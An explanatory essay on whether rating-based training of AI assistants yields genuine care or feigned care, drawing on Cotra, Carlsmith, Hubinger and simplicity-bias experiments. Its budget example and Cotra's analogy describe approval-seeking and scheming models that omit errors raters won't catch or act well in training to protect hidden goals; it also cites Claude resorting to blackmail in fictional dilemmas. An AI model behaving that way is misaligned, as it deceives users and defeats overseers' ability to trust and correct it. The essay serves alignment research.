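# Whether genuine care is the simplest way for an AI to appear caring

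## How the same ratings can fit different motives

Rating is one of the main ways developers train AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to be helpful. People or other AI models score the assistant's answers, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more common. Assistants trained this way mostly behave as though they cared about their users, but researchers disagree about what that behaviour is evidence of. Some optimists hold that a model that does well across very varied ratings probably does care about the people it helps, since pretending would also require a model of the raters and a way of deciding what to show them. Sceptics reply that a capable model may have both anyway.

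### How a developer makes an assistant

A neural network is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which together determine its output for each input. The weights start out random. In a 2023 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, the host Rob Wiblin fairly describes how training changes them. The training process works out whether the network would have done slightly better at its task with each weight a little higher or lower, adjusts the weights accordingly, and repeats this with new examples. Nobody writes down the resulting rules, and usually nobody knows what they are.

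In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers feed the network a huge quantity of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust the weights until it predicts well which word comes next. The resulting network can continue almost any document, but it can be difficult to use and can produce harmful text, as the Georgetown University research centre CSET notes in *How Developers Steer Language Model Outputs*. The network also learns a great deal about the world. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI risk at the foundation Open Philanthropy, argues in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) that rough statistics about language are enough only for middling predictions. High accuracy across many kinds of text pushes a network to learn deeper regularities, such as how cause and effect work and how people think. This learned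 knowledge of the world, including people, raters and training itself, is called the network's world model.

Fine-tuning then turns the predictor into an assistant. Developers first adjust the network's weights so that it imitates examples of good responses. Next, the model answers many requests, a rater scores the answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Learning from scores is called reinforcement learning. Because human judgement is slow and expensive, developers commonly train a separate network, called a preference model, to score the answers instead.

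Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, relies heavily on AI judgement. It has published a constitution, a long statement of the character it wants Claude to have. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses this text directly in training, to generate synthetic data and to rank responses. An earlier version of the company's character training used only data that Claude had generated, according to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quotes, though human researchers closely checked how each trait affected the model's behaviour. "Rater" refers to all these judges, human or AI.

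Raters make mistakes, and so do the preference models that stand in for them. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that selecting training examples by their scores from Anthropic's preference model worked worse than simply filtering out bad behaviour. They suspect that the scores were a poor measure of good conduct in the dilemmas involved.

A model that learns from scores can also learn about whoever gives them. According to Cotra's 2022 essay, human feedback reveals what people look for when they rate, what they do and don't understand, and which biases they have. An AI's rater model is whatever it has learned that lets it predict how raters will judge an output. The rater model is part of the assistant's world model, whereas the preference model is separate from the assistant and scores its outputs.

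### What a score leaves open

Raters score the network's answers, and training uses those scores to adjust its weights. Nothing in this procedure checks why the network gave an answer, so networks with quite different inner workings can earn the same scores if they give the same answers to the requests that come up in training.

The gap is easy to measure in image classifiers. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) gives a toy example in which a small network learned to tell stars from moons and did well on new pictures of the same sort. Tests with the objects in other places showed that it had learned where in the frame each kind of object tended to appear. The experimenters intended it to learn shape, but nothing in the training pictures distinguished that rule from the one it learned.

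Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) ran a fuller test in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* They sorted pictures of simple shapes on a black background into three classes so that colour, shape, size and orientation always went together. Every picture in one class might show a small red square, for instance. A network could reach a perfect score by learning any one of these cues. At test time the experimenters separated the cues, with pictures such as a square in the triangles' colour, and checked which cue the answers followed. All three kinds of network followed colour, with close to 100% of answers matching it. Two of them ignored the other cues, and their accuracy on shape fell to a third, the level of guessing. The third picked up a little of the other cues. The order of preference barely changed across ten runs from different random starting weights. When the experimenters left out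 colour as a cue, size became the dominant one.

The matter was settled by inductive bias, a training method's tendency to find one solution rather than another when both fit the data. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, uses the same swap of colours in his 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, but he overstates the result when he says that the network always goes by colour. In the experiments of *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), changing the small formula that each artificial neuron applies could steer a network towards either of two equally valid cues. Researchers also don't agree on why networks usually go by colour. Scimeca and colleagues attribute it to colour having the shortest description, while *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) traces it to colour's large share of the variation among the raw images. It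 is even harder to say what "simple" should mean for something like a motive.

Better training data can also separate two rules that would otherwise fit equally well. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), Park, Lee and colleagues drew handwritten digits in patterned textures and fitted simple classifiers on top of existing image networks. When the texture always matched the digit in training, the classifiers got only 0.5% of the mismatched test pictures right and nearly always answered by texture. When texture and digit matched no more often than chance, they got 59% right. Such gains were fragile, though. In a related test with photographs, where the researchers trained whole networks, one more pass over data with matching textures cut accuracy on mismatched pictures from about 31% to 5%.

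Something similar happens with language models. Kutasov and colleagues wanted Claude to stop taking unethical shortcuts, such as blackmail, in fictional dilemmas. When they trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined the shortcut, the rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When they used transcripts in which the assistant also declined but more often explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. The explanations were part of the visible answer, so this was still training on outputs. But thousands of examples of the right action had left much of the model's later behaviour undetermined.

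Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) raise a worry of this kind in *Claude's Constitution*, published by Anthropic. If developers taught Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that did the person no good, the model might learn the general lesson that covering itself matters more than the person's needs. They offer this as a conjecture about generalisation, but many raters would approve of the trained behaviour in their example.

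### Saints, sycophants and schemers

The best-known illustration of the problem comes from Cotra's *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021), in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no trusted adult to turn to. The child must hire someone to run the company and look after the child's life, using interviews or work trials, without CVs or references. Some applicants are saints, who want to manage the estate well and look out for the child's long-term interests. Others are sycophants, who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term or satisfies the letter of the instructions. The rest are schemers, who have their own agendas and want control of the money.

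In Cotra's analogy, an eight-year-old hiring someone to run a company stands for a human developer training a model, and the applicants stand for models that training might produce. The child could ask applicants to explain their strategies, but couldn't tell a sound strategy from one that only sounds good. Choosing the applicant whose decisions best match the child's own would be worse, because a company run on an eight-year-old's decisions would probably fail. The child could also give applicants a long trial and hire whoever seemed to get the best results, but a sycophant or a patient schemer could win the job that way as easily as a saint.

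The candidates in the analogy are people with feelings and life histories, so the dispute about AI needs definitions that assume less. In the functional sense, care is a disposition to choose actions because they benefit the person helped, whether or not anyone will see or reward them. This definition leaves open whether the AI feels anything. It is close to Anthropic's stated aim. Askell and colleagues want Claude's helpfulness to come from "deep and genuine care for users' overall flourishing", which they distinguish from pleasing the user. In the constitution, Anthropic also asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested or observed. Care can also be unwelcome. Amanda Askell, one of the constitution's lead authors, says in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) that telling people something hard to hear can be a way of showing care.

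Feigned care is behaviour that looks caring but that the model chooses for another reason, which need not involve a further plan. An approval-seeker, Cotra's sycophant, picks whatever it predicts raters will score highly. A schemer has a long-term goal unrelated to the user's good, and behaves well in training to serve that goal later. In Cotra's example, a model that designs drugs stays curious about physics and chemistry because this curiosity happens to earn it good scores early in training. Later the model understands that it is in training, and acts as its developers hope so that they will not train the curiosity away. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, takes the word "schemer" from Cotra but limits it to models that play along with training specifically to gain power for themselves or other AIs. The wider sense is enough for comparing motives.

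### The household budget

Suppose a user asks an assistant to check a household budget for the year. The sheet includes a note that the rent rises by $300 a month from March, but the monthly columns use the old rent through December. The family will end the year with $3,000 less than the sheet shows. The columns add up correctly, so a hurried rater who checks the sums will miss the error. Assume the assistant has noticed it, since even a caring assistant could miss it by reading carelessly, and this example is about motive.

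| | The rater will notice the error | The rater will not notice it | Nobody is rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Reports the error | Reports the error | Reports the error |
| Approval-seeker | Reports the error | Leaves it out if a smoother answer would score higher | Answers as if for the usual rater |
| Schemer | Reports the error | Gives whichever answer best protects its later plans | Does whatever suits its own goal |

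With an attentive rater, all three give the same answer and get the same score. However many budgets of this kind go into training, the ratings will be the same for each motive, so if training produces one motive rather than another, the cause has to be inductive bias. Hubinger likewise says that saints and schemers can't be told apart by their behaviour during training.

A hurried rater who would have missed the error might be delighted to hear about it, and then the approval-seeker reports it just as the caring model does. The two behave differently only if the rater penalizes the report, for example because they like short, reassuring answers and mark down a complication without checking it. The caring answer then gets the lower score, so the ratings do differ by motive. The schemer's behavior depends on what it thinks its developers are selecting for. Cotra has it acting exactly as a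 saint would. Carlsmith points out that where the training signal is faulty, a model that is gaming the signal need not look well-behaved even in training, so a schemer might not mention the rent either.

When a model can tell that nobody is rating it, care still gives it a reason to mention the error in the rent. Approval-seeking does too, if an attentive rater would have wanted the error mentioned, because an approval-seeker keeps consulting its model of what a rater would want whether or not it will be scored. A schemer doesn't care about a stranger's rent. It may report the error in case someone is watching, or skip it to save effort. One would expect worse from it only when the task affects its own goal. Real models may also have dispositions that fit none of these three descriptions, such as a habit of checking spreadsheets thoroughly.

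A developer who later discovers the missing rent can rate such answers lower and train the AI again. Cotra doubts that this settles much. An AI that seeks approval might move towards care, or it might learn which omissions people eventually discover, and either result would fit the new ratings.

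## The argument premise by premise

When an approval-seeking AI checks a household budget, it has to notice that the rent is missing, just as a caring assistant does. It then also has to work out whether the rater would like to hear about it. The optimists' argument that genuine care is simpler depends on this extra step.

### Five premises and a conclusion

The numbered argument is a reconstruction from scattered essays and comment threads, and the people who made parts of it may not accept the whole. In it, "policy" means a rule that determines what the model does in each situation.

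1. Fit: a caring policy and a pretending policy can both score well on varied ratings of helpfulness.
2. Cost: pretence needs what care needs, which is knowledge of what would help, plus a rater model and a step that decides what to show.
3. Selection: when two policies score equally well, training tends to produce the cheaper one.
4. Coverage: no third disposition scores as well and costs less than both.
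5. Persistence: the policy that training produces goes on acting as care would in new situations.

Conclusion: a model that does well across very varied ratings probably cares about the people it helps.

The optimist needs Fit, the premise that care and pretence score equally well in training, even though it sounds like a concession to the sceptic. If pretence scored higher, training would favour it, and its disadvantage under Cost might not matter. When the scores are equal, Cost and Selection imply that training favours care over pretence, and Coverage implies that it favours care over every other alternative. The argument also needs Persistence, because a model that helped people only in situations like those in training wouldn't have the disposition that the conclusion ascribes to it.

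*AI is easy to control*, a 2023 essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, contains several of these ideas. In passages quoted in a critical reply, *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, they say that values shared by almost everyone in a society "cannot be very complex", since children must be able to learn them within a few years. They add that an AI that learns morality first will want to stay moral as it becomes more powerful. They also say that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the AI's weights, would dismantle the circuitry behind a secret murder plot and turn it into something that improves performance.

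The remark about the plot already includes Cost and Selection, because a plot takes up parts of the network that could be raising the score. But the remark is about schemers. An approval-seeker's model of its rater raises its score, so this reasoning doesn't imply that gradient descent would remove it.

More recent optimists put more weight on what models learn from text. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2025) holds that models learn what good and bad are in pretraining and that later training quickly pushes them into "the good attractor", a state that training tends to reach from many starting points. In a comment on Evan Hubinger's essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Garriga-Alonso adds that pretraining leaves a "huge, well-specified concept for good" in the model. On this view, training for helpfulness only has to connect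 the model's behaviour to a concept it already has.

### Why the tasks have to be varied

Cotra's 2022 essay calls this sort of training "human feedback on diverse tasks", with examples including software development, novel-writing, game play and forecasting. Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, assumes the same sort of training but reaches a much more optimistic conclusion. The variety of tasks matters to the argument because it makes some ways of earning a high score much harder than others.

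Suppose three users write to the assistant. One sends the household budget. Another wants a script that deletes duplicate photos by matching file names, but the photos come from two phones that both named their first picture IMG_0001, so the script would delete pictures that aren't duplicates. The third has written a short story for a competition, in which the narrator's brother dies on page two but comes to dinner on page five.

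A hurried rater would be easy to please in each case. For the budget, the assistant could confirm that the columns add up and put the totals in a neat table. For the photos, it could write code that runs without errors on a small test folder, and for the story, it could offer warm praise and move a few commas. But these tricks don't carry over to other tasks, so an assistant that relied on them would need new ones for almost every kind of request. Over thousands of kinds, the list would become very long.

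One principle is enough for all three requests: work out what the person is trying to achieve, and do what gets them there. Following it leads the AI to take account of the rent, the file names and the brother. The principle can be short because the world model contains the detailed knowledge it relies on, such as how phones name their pictures.

The policy "work out what this rater will like, and do that" is just as general as genuine care. It covers the same requests, uses the same world model and doesn't get longer as the tasks multiply. So variety in training is good evidence against an assistant that relies on many separate tricks, which supports Coverage, but much weaker evidence against an approval-seeker. Cotra also starts from varied training, and ends up worried about an approval-seeking model.

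Variety among raters can also lead an approval-seeker to report an error that most raters would miss. Suppose raters who notice the missing rent take off five points if the assistant doesn't mention it, while raters who don't notice give one point more to a smooth answer that leaves it out. If a fraction p of the raters notice, mentioning the rent changes the expected score by 5p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above one sixth. An approval-seeker that can't tell which rater it has will therefore report the error if it expects more than one rater in six to notice.

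This is good for the family, but it isn't evidence of a better motive. It still gives the optimist some support. An approval-seeker could score even higher by telling the raters apart and giving each the answer they like, but it would need a more detailed model of the raters to do so. The more the raters differ, the more detailed that model would have to be.

### Where each premise could fail

Fit fails on any task where the two policies earn different scores, such as when a rater marks down the unwelcome news about the rent. A few such cases among thousands might do little harm, but Hubinger is concerned with a more systematic failure. In his 2025 essay, he grants that most current models are "pretty well aligned", but in reply to Garriga-Alonso he describes future training that puts heavy pressure on objectives that directly reward seeking power and resources. Any model that scored well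 would have to seek them. A kind model that held back would score lower, even though pretraining had made kindness easy to find.

Simplicity might still favour care when another policy scores higher. Cotra proposes a test of this kind of hope in the Cold Takes appendices to the 2022 essay. Researchers would show that a model can recognise red, reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it will approach purple ones instead because that goal is more natural to learn. Cotra expects most people, including many optimists, to think such a result would be very hard to produce. If they are right, simplicity may decide between policies that score equally, but nobody should count on it to outweigh a clear difference in score.

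The Cost premise assumes that a pretender has to know what would help. That is reasonable when the rater is an expert who will look for the rent increase, since only an assistant that finds it can satisfy that rater. But a hurried rater will be satisfied with an assistant that never read the note about the rent. Pretending then avoids some of the work that caring requires, so it could take less effort overall. The premise is also weaker if the AI learns to predict the rater well anyway, as sceptics think a capable AI will, because pretending then requires little extra.

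If a pretender needs all the knowledge that a caring model needs, the complexity of human values doesn't affect the comparison, because it adds equally to both policies. If a pretender can do without some of that knowledge, care is at a disadvantage. Belrose and Pope's claim that values are easy to learn helps the optimist mainly in this second case, because the disadvantage is smaller if the claim is true.

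However, children's quick learning is decent evidence about how hard values are to know, though it is poor evidence about how easily a mind without human drives would adopt them. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, thinks children become kind largely because evolution gave them innate drives to be sociable and fit in. Nobody knows in detail how the drives behind compassion work, and Byrnes points out that human ratings capture adults' preferences, which differ from those drives. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* describes an alien child born wanting to sort pebbles. Rewards could teach the child our language, but it might go on wanting to sort pebbles. The same essay includes a guess that a description of human values would take up less than a gigabyte. An AI could learn that much, but "Knowing what humans want doesn't make AI care".

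In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) give the most direct defence of something like Selection. They expect a model to end up caring about something close to what its developers train for, because gradient descent can adjust every weight in the network. Similarly, someone who grows up where everybody thinks lending money at interest is immoral will very likely come to think so too. They also argue that suspecting a hidden motive requires specific evidence. For example, it is implausible that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office is planning to poison everyone, unless there is some sign of it.

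The cookie example is a fair reply to people who see schemers everywhere, but it does little to rule out approval-seeking, since plenty of people bring cookies to work because they want their colleagues to like them. Barnett and colleagues also make the fair point that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. But an AI that seeks approval wouldn't need such a plot. Barnett and colleagues themselves count sycophancy among the most plausible future risks, along with reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing the job.

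Some optimists claim more broadly that models come to sincerely want whatever training rewards. Even if that is true, it is reassuring only when training rewards helping people. If training rewards winning the rater's approval, the model would sincerely want approval.

Human history offers modest support for Selection. A contribution to *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* observes that developers will select AIs for doing things people like, or for appearing kind. The contributor writes that the case for expecting this to produce kindness seems about as good as the case one could have made in advance for humans, who did turn out kind, but acknowledges that humans are a sample of one.

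The selection premise would fail if something other than simplicity decided between policies with equal scores. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* describes one way this could happen. A smart agent with almost any goal can score well once it understands that it has to, and gradient descent then improves its ability to score without changing its goal. The order in which the model learned things might also decide which policy is selected. The number of possible hidden goals might too, although Belrose and Pope argue against that kind of counting argument in a separate essay.

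Coverage is the hardest premise to establish because it is a claim about every disposition nobody has thought of yet, and one simpler rival to genuine care would refute it. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* describes a common worry that training produces a tangle of strange drives and rules of thumb that happen to earn high scores. The three requests suggest that such a tangle would have to be large. But a network with billions of weights has room for many rules of thumb, and it isn't obvious that training would ever replace them with one principle.

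*Does Claude care about others the same way humans do?* (2026) proposes a neater rival. According to the paper, such a model's goal is most naturally described as figuring out what character its makers want and then playing it. If that character is caring, the model will tell the family about the rent. But it will do so because the character would, so its answer could change if its makers seemed to want something different.

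The danger for Persistence is that a model has come to care about something that merely accompanies people's good in training. Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes this objection in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*. He expects an AI to predict easily what people want, but he expects its own concerns to match those wishes only under the narrow conditions of training and to diverge as conditions change and the AI becomes more capable. He compares this to human beings, who understood what leads to more descendants but invented birth control and ice cream because they had come to want things that used to go along with it. Barnett and colleagues reject comparisons with evolution because natural selection can act only on genes, which contain nothing of what a person learns in life.

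*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, further argues that people will get something from an AI that can reshape the world only if it cares about them "in precisely the right way." A disposition could pass as care in every budget and short story the AI works on and still not meet that standard. The standard is stricter than the functional definition of care, so the optimist could be right about care but wrong about safety.

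Persistence can also fail in a less dramatic way. *Does Claude care about others the same way humans do?* describes a hypothetical kind of help that a person can't understand and that will seem to hurt them, for a reason they will never learn, as when an owner takes a pet to the vet. Raters would seldom reward such help, so high ratings are little evidence of whether a model would give it. But this is an awkward test of care, because many people wouldn't want an AI to overrule them for their own good.

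Care would also have to survive further training. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* argues that there is no reason for gradient descent to preserve a network's old goals when it builds more general and capable algorithms into the network. Garriga-Alonso hopes that each well-behaved model can help supervise the next, since the new model will be less capable than its supervisor for most of its training. Hubinger agrees that this is the main hope but expects the gap between successive models to keep growing. Byrnes adds that Belrose and Pope's case covers only AI trained much like today's language models. In a comment under Byrnes's essay, Belrose rejects this, saying that their case holds for almost any system whose developers adjust its internals directly.

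### The strong version and the weak version

The strong version of the argument says that training on varied ratings is likely to produce care. Garriga-Alonso comes close to this claim but is "fairly convinced" rather than certain. Readers of Garriga-Alonso's essay soon offered counterexamples. One had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned document and received invented ones that looked like what the reader had asked for. Another reader replied that invented quotations will resemble the request whether or not the model is trying to please. Garriga-Alonso attributed the invented quotations to unreliability but called the example "a bit of an update". An assistant that cared and knew it couldn't read the document would have said so, but it is hard to tell from outside whether ChatGPT knew.

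Other confident optimists make claims about something narrower than care. Wheaton puts the probability of deceptive alignment, roughly what a schemer does, at under 1%. Byrnes reports that Belrose and Pope put the probability of human extinction due to AI at 1%. Both estimates could be correct even if many AIs were approval-seekers that left out facts, such as the rent, whenever the rater would rather not hear them.

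The weak version of the argument is only that care has an advantage, which other forces may outweigh. Its premises are that pretending to care takes something more than caring does, and that training is somewhat sensitive to the difference. A person could accept both and still expect most models to seek approval, for instance because careless raters keep rewarding smooth answers. *Alignment By Default*, an early essay with a similarly modest conclusion, put the chance that ordinary AI development would produce aligned AI at about 10%.

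The strong version requires much more, because all five premises must be true. Someone who gave each premise a 90% chance, and treated them as independent, would give all five together only a 59% chance. That is the chance that this argument for care works, not the chance of care itself, which could still result if a premise were false.

Some optimists in 2026 don't use the argument. *An Explication of Alignment Optimism* (January 2026) says that casual optimists defend their view badly, because they point out that Claude is nice and can do some moral philosophy, which doesn't answer the worry about what long stretches of reinforcement learning will do. The essay bases its own hopes on the chance that the first AI systems to transform the economy will be quite limited, and acknowledges that most of its trust in current models comes from what they can't do. The researcher David Dalrymple,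 discussed in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), finds current models more aligned than he expected but still puts the existential risk from AI at 5% or more.

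## What "simple" means and whether training favours it

The optimist's argument works only if training produces the simpler of two policies that score equally well. Whether it does depends on what "simpler" means. People who discuss the question have at least four measures in mind, and a policy can be simple by one and complex by another.

### Four measures of simplicity

Hubinger measures a policy's simplicity by its description length, the number of bits of code needed to specify it. Carlsmith calls this "re-writing simplicity". To measure it, you would work out what rule the network's weights carry out, write that rule in a programming language such as Python, and see how long the program is. The idea comes from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program can print it,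 while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it. No procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in every case, so experimenters use stand-ins, such as how far a compression program can shrink the data.

The length of a program depends on the language. In a language with a built-in command for "what this rater would like" but none for "what would help this person", approval-seeking might take one line and care might take hundreds. A language with only the second command would reverse the result. Computer scientists often set this problem aside because a program that translates one language into another has a fixed length, so changing languages alters any description length by no more than a constant. Carlsmith replies that it isn't clear when such constants matter. They could matter here, since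 the translator might be much longer than the difference in length between the two policies. According to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), the choice of language is itself part of the inductive bias. For a neural network, the nearest thing to a language is its architecture and what it has already learned.

Carlsmith often prefers to count how many of the network's weights (parameters) a policy uses. This measure is vaguer, but it doesn't require choosing a programming language, and weights are a resource that training actually has to allocate.

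A policy can also be simple in the sense that many settings of a network's weights produce it. If someone repeatedly set all the weights at random and recorded what each resulting network did, some policies would turn up far more often than others. A search through the possible settings would presumably be more likely to find those policies.

A policy's speed depends on how much computation it needs each time it acts, and a short program can be very slow. A chess program that tries every possible continuation takes only a few lines to write, but it would never finish a game. Similarly, an instruction to predict the rater's reaction might take few bits to specify but a lot of computation to carry out for every answer.

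Carlsmith warns against another use of the word, "trivial simplicity", which treats "simple" as meaning "likely". If a thousand people in a town are equally likely to be a murderer, "the murderer is a man" is more likely than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" only because more of the townspeople fit it. Defining "simple" as "likely" makes it true by definition that training favours simple policies, but gives no evidence that it favours care. The optimist needs a measure by which care is simpler for some reason other than being likely, and evidence that training favours what is simple by that measure.

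### A ceiling on probability

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, apply a formula that connects how common a policy is with how short its description is:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here f is a function, a rule that gives an output for every input. P(f) is the probability that randomly chosen weights produce f. K(f) is an estimate of the function's Kolmogorov complexity in bits. The numbers a and b depend on the kind of network but not on f. The first determines how steeply the limit falls with each extra bit, and the second moves the whole limit up or down.

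If a is 1, each extra bit halves the limit, so the limit for a policy that is ten bits shorter is 2^10 (about 1,000) times higher. If a is 0.5, it is only 2^5 (32) times higher.

However, the formula gives only a ceiling on each policy's probability, and the actual probability can be far lower. Suppose the ceiling is one in a million for a caring policy and one in a billion for a slightly longer approval-seeking policy. If the caring policy's actual probability were one in a trillion and the approval-seeking policy's were at its ceiling, approval-seeking would be 1,000 times as common despite its longer description. Valle Pérez and colleagues cite further results suggesting that functions drawn at random usually lie fairly close to their ceilings. Those results are useful for predicting the general pattern, but they guarantee little about one particular function picked in advance.

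The formula also holds only if the procedure that turns weights into functions has a short description and many different settings of the weights give the same function. Even then, as Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge, it implies only that if a network is biased, the bias will follow this pattern, and doesn't prove that there is a bias.

Carlsmith's more basic worry is that the result may be nearly trivial. Morse code uses a single dot for E because E is so common in English. One could likewise design a code that gives the shortest descriptions to whatever functions random weights produce most often. Those functions would then have short descriptions however strange they were, and this would work for any way of choosing the weights. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) makes the related point that every predictor corresponds to some measure of description length, so every predictor can be seen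 as having some bias towards simplicity. Carlsmith hasn't looked into the formula in depth, and he notes that Chris Mingard, who has studied it, considers it non-trivial.

An experimenter can avoid the worry by choosing a measure of simplicity without looking at the network, then checking whether the network favours what is simple by that measure. Carlsmith finds such experiments more substantive.

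### Random networks and trained networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues ran such an experiment on a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, and a function assigns yes or no to each, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. They set the weights at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function came up. They then wrote each function as a string of 128 ones and zeros and measured how far it could be compressed, using a method related to the one behind zip files. The functions that came up often were all highly compressible. They estimated, by extending the curve that fitted their samples, that the most common function was about 39 orders of magnitude more probable than the rarest. Other measures of complexity, such as the length of the shortest logical formula for the function, gave broadly similar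 results.

But people train networks with gradient descent, not by setting the weights at random until the network works. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) asked whether gradient descent finds the same functions as random sampling of weights would. In their main test, a network learned to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using 10,000 images. They trained it a million times from different starting weights and recorded how each trained copy labelled 100 new images. There are about 10^30 ways to label 100 images as odd or even, and a large network could produce almost any of them and still fit the training images perfectly.

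For comparison, the experimenters used a mathematical approximation to estimate how often random weights that fit the training images would give each labelling. The two sets of probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The same few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods.

This matters for motives because a caring policy and an approval-seeking one can also agree throughout training and differ only on new cases. If gradient descent behaves roughly like setting the weights at random, it should usually produce whichever policy results from more of the possible settings. Hubinger takes the result as evidence that the order in which a network learns things matters little, though he leans only slightly towards that view. However, the comparison covers only fairly probable functions, because the rest were too rare to appear in either sample.

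Another weakness of the early experiments was that all the networks were biased towards simplicity, so something else about the networks might have explained their success. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the bias. They returned to the task with seven yes-or-no inputs, using a ten-layer network in which a wider spread of starting weights weakens the preference for simple functions. They trained the network on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested it on the rest. When the correct function was simple, the strongly biased network made far fewer mistakes than the weakly biased one. When the correct function was very complex, both did badly. A learner that picked at random from all the functions fitting the training data did no better than guessing.

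Even in the weakly biased network, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times more probable than the average function. The network still usually produced complex functions, because there are so many more of them. The number of possible functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. In the strongly biased network, the probability of each function roughly halved with each extra bit, so the two effects cancelled out, and a network with randomly set parameters was about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity.

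Even if care is simpler than any one approval-seeking policy, many such policies together can cancel its advantage, which weakens the optimistic case. Suppose a caring policy is ten bits shorter than each of its approval-seeking rivals and 1,024 times as probable as any one of them. If only one rival fits the ratings, training is almost certain to produce the caring policy. If 100 rivals fit, the caring policy still has about a 91% chance, but if 1,024 fit, its chance is only 50%. There may also be many caring policies, so the comparison depends on how many policies of each kind fit the ratings as well as on how long each one is.

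Some newer work studies networks closer to those behind today's assistants, which are generally transformers and are usually trained with weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. Musat (2026) proves in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* that, for an idealised transformer that runs the same layers in a loop, the smallest weights that can carry out a function are closely tied to the length of its shortest program. This makes it more plausible that measuring simplicity by weights and by program length will give similar answers. But the proof concerns the best possible solution, which training may never find. It also describes how a ratio behaves as programs become very long, so it can't show which of two million-bit policies is simpler by weight when their lengths differ by only ten bits. Musat's preliminary work suggests that the usual ways of choosing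 random weights do not favour short programs as an ideal simplicity-based learner would.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) applies the idea of commonness to a real language model, Pythia 31M, by estimating how likely random weights are to produce almost the same predictions as the trained model. Researchers could in principle use such a method to compare two models with different motives, but Pythia 31M is far too weak to be a convincing example of either care or pretence.

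All of these systems are much smaller than an assistant. The ten-layer network has roughly 15,000 weights and gives a single yes or no, whereas Carlsmith puts GPT-4 at around a trillion weights, and an assistant may write several pages. Mingard and colleagues also checked their 2025 results on images of digits and everyday objects and found a similar pattern, but those networks were still small and learned from at most 5,000 images. Mingard and colleagues suggest that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from other biases, which the training procedure adds to the simplicity bias of random weights.

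The experimental networks also began with random weights and learned from correct labels, whereas fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model and uses ratings. The outcome then depends on how easily training can reach each policy from that model, which may have little to do with how often random weights would produce that policy.

### When the simple rule is the wrong one

Even a strong bias towards simplicity would help the optimist only if care were the simple option. The image classifiers that learned colour instead of shape show that the bias can favour a shallow cue over the one the developers intended. To test how far this can go, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built data in which one simple cue and 249 more complex ones each gave the right answer every time. They defined one cue as simpler than another if it took fewer straight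 pieces to draw the boundary between the two classes. The networks used only the simple cue. Scrambling it reduced them to guessing, but their answers did not change when all 249 others were scrambled.

They got the same result with pictures that had a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always went with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks learned to read the digit and ignored the vehicle, although one could classify the vehicles with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

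In another test, the simple cue gave at most 95% accuracy, while the complex cues gave 100%. The networks still relied on the simple cue, and got about 95% of new cases right. When the experimenters removed it, the same networks learned the complex cues and got everything right. This is only weak evidence that simplicity can withstand steady pressure from the scores, and so gives little support to the hope that care will survive careless ratings. The networks with the simple cue scored between 98% and nearly 100% on the training data, probably because they had memorised many of the exceptions, so training had little left to correct.

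These data sets are artificial because, as Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, it is hard to say exactly what counts as a cue in ordinary data. They rigorously define the bias and establish it for networks with a single hidden layer. Transformers may also have an extreme form of it. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites work showing that transformers prefer simple functions so strongly that researchers can construct noisy data sets from which the models fail to learn.

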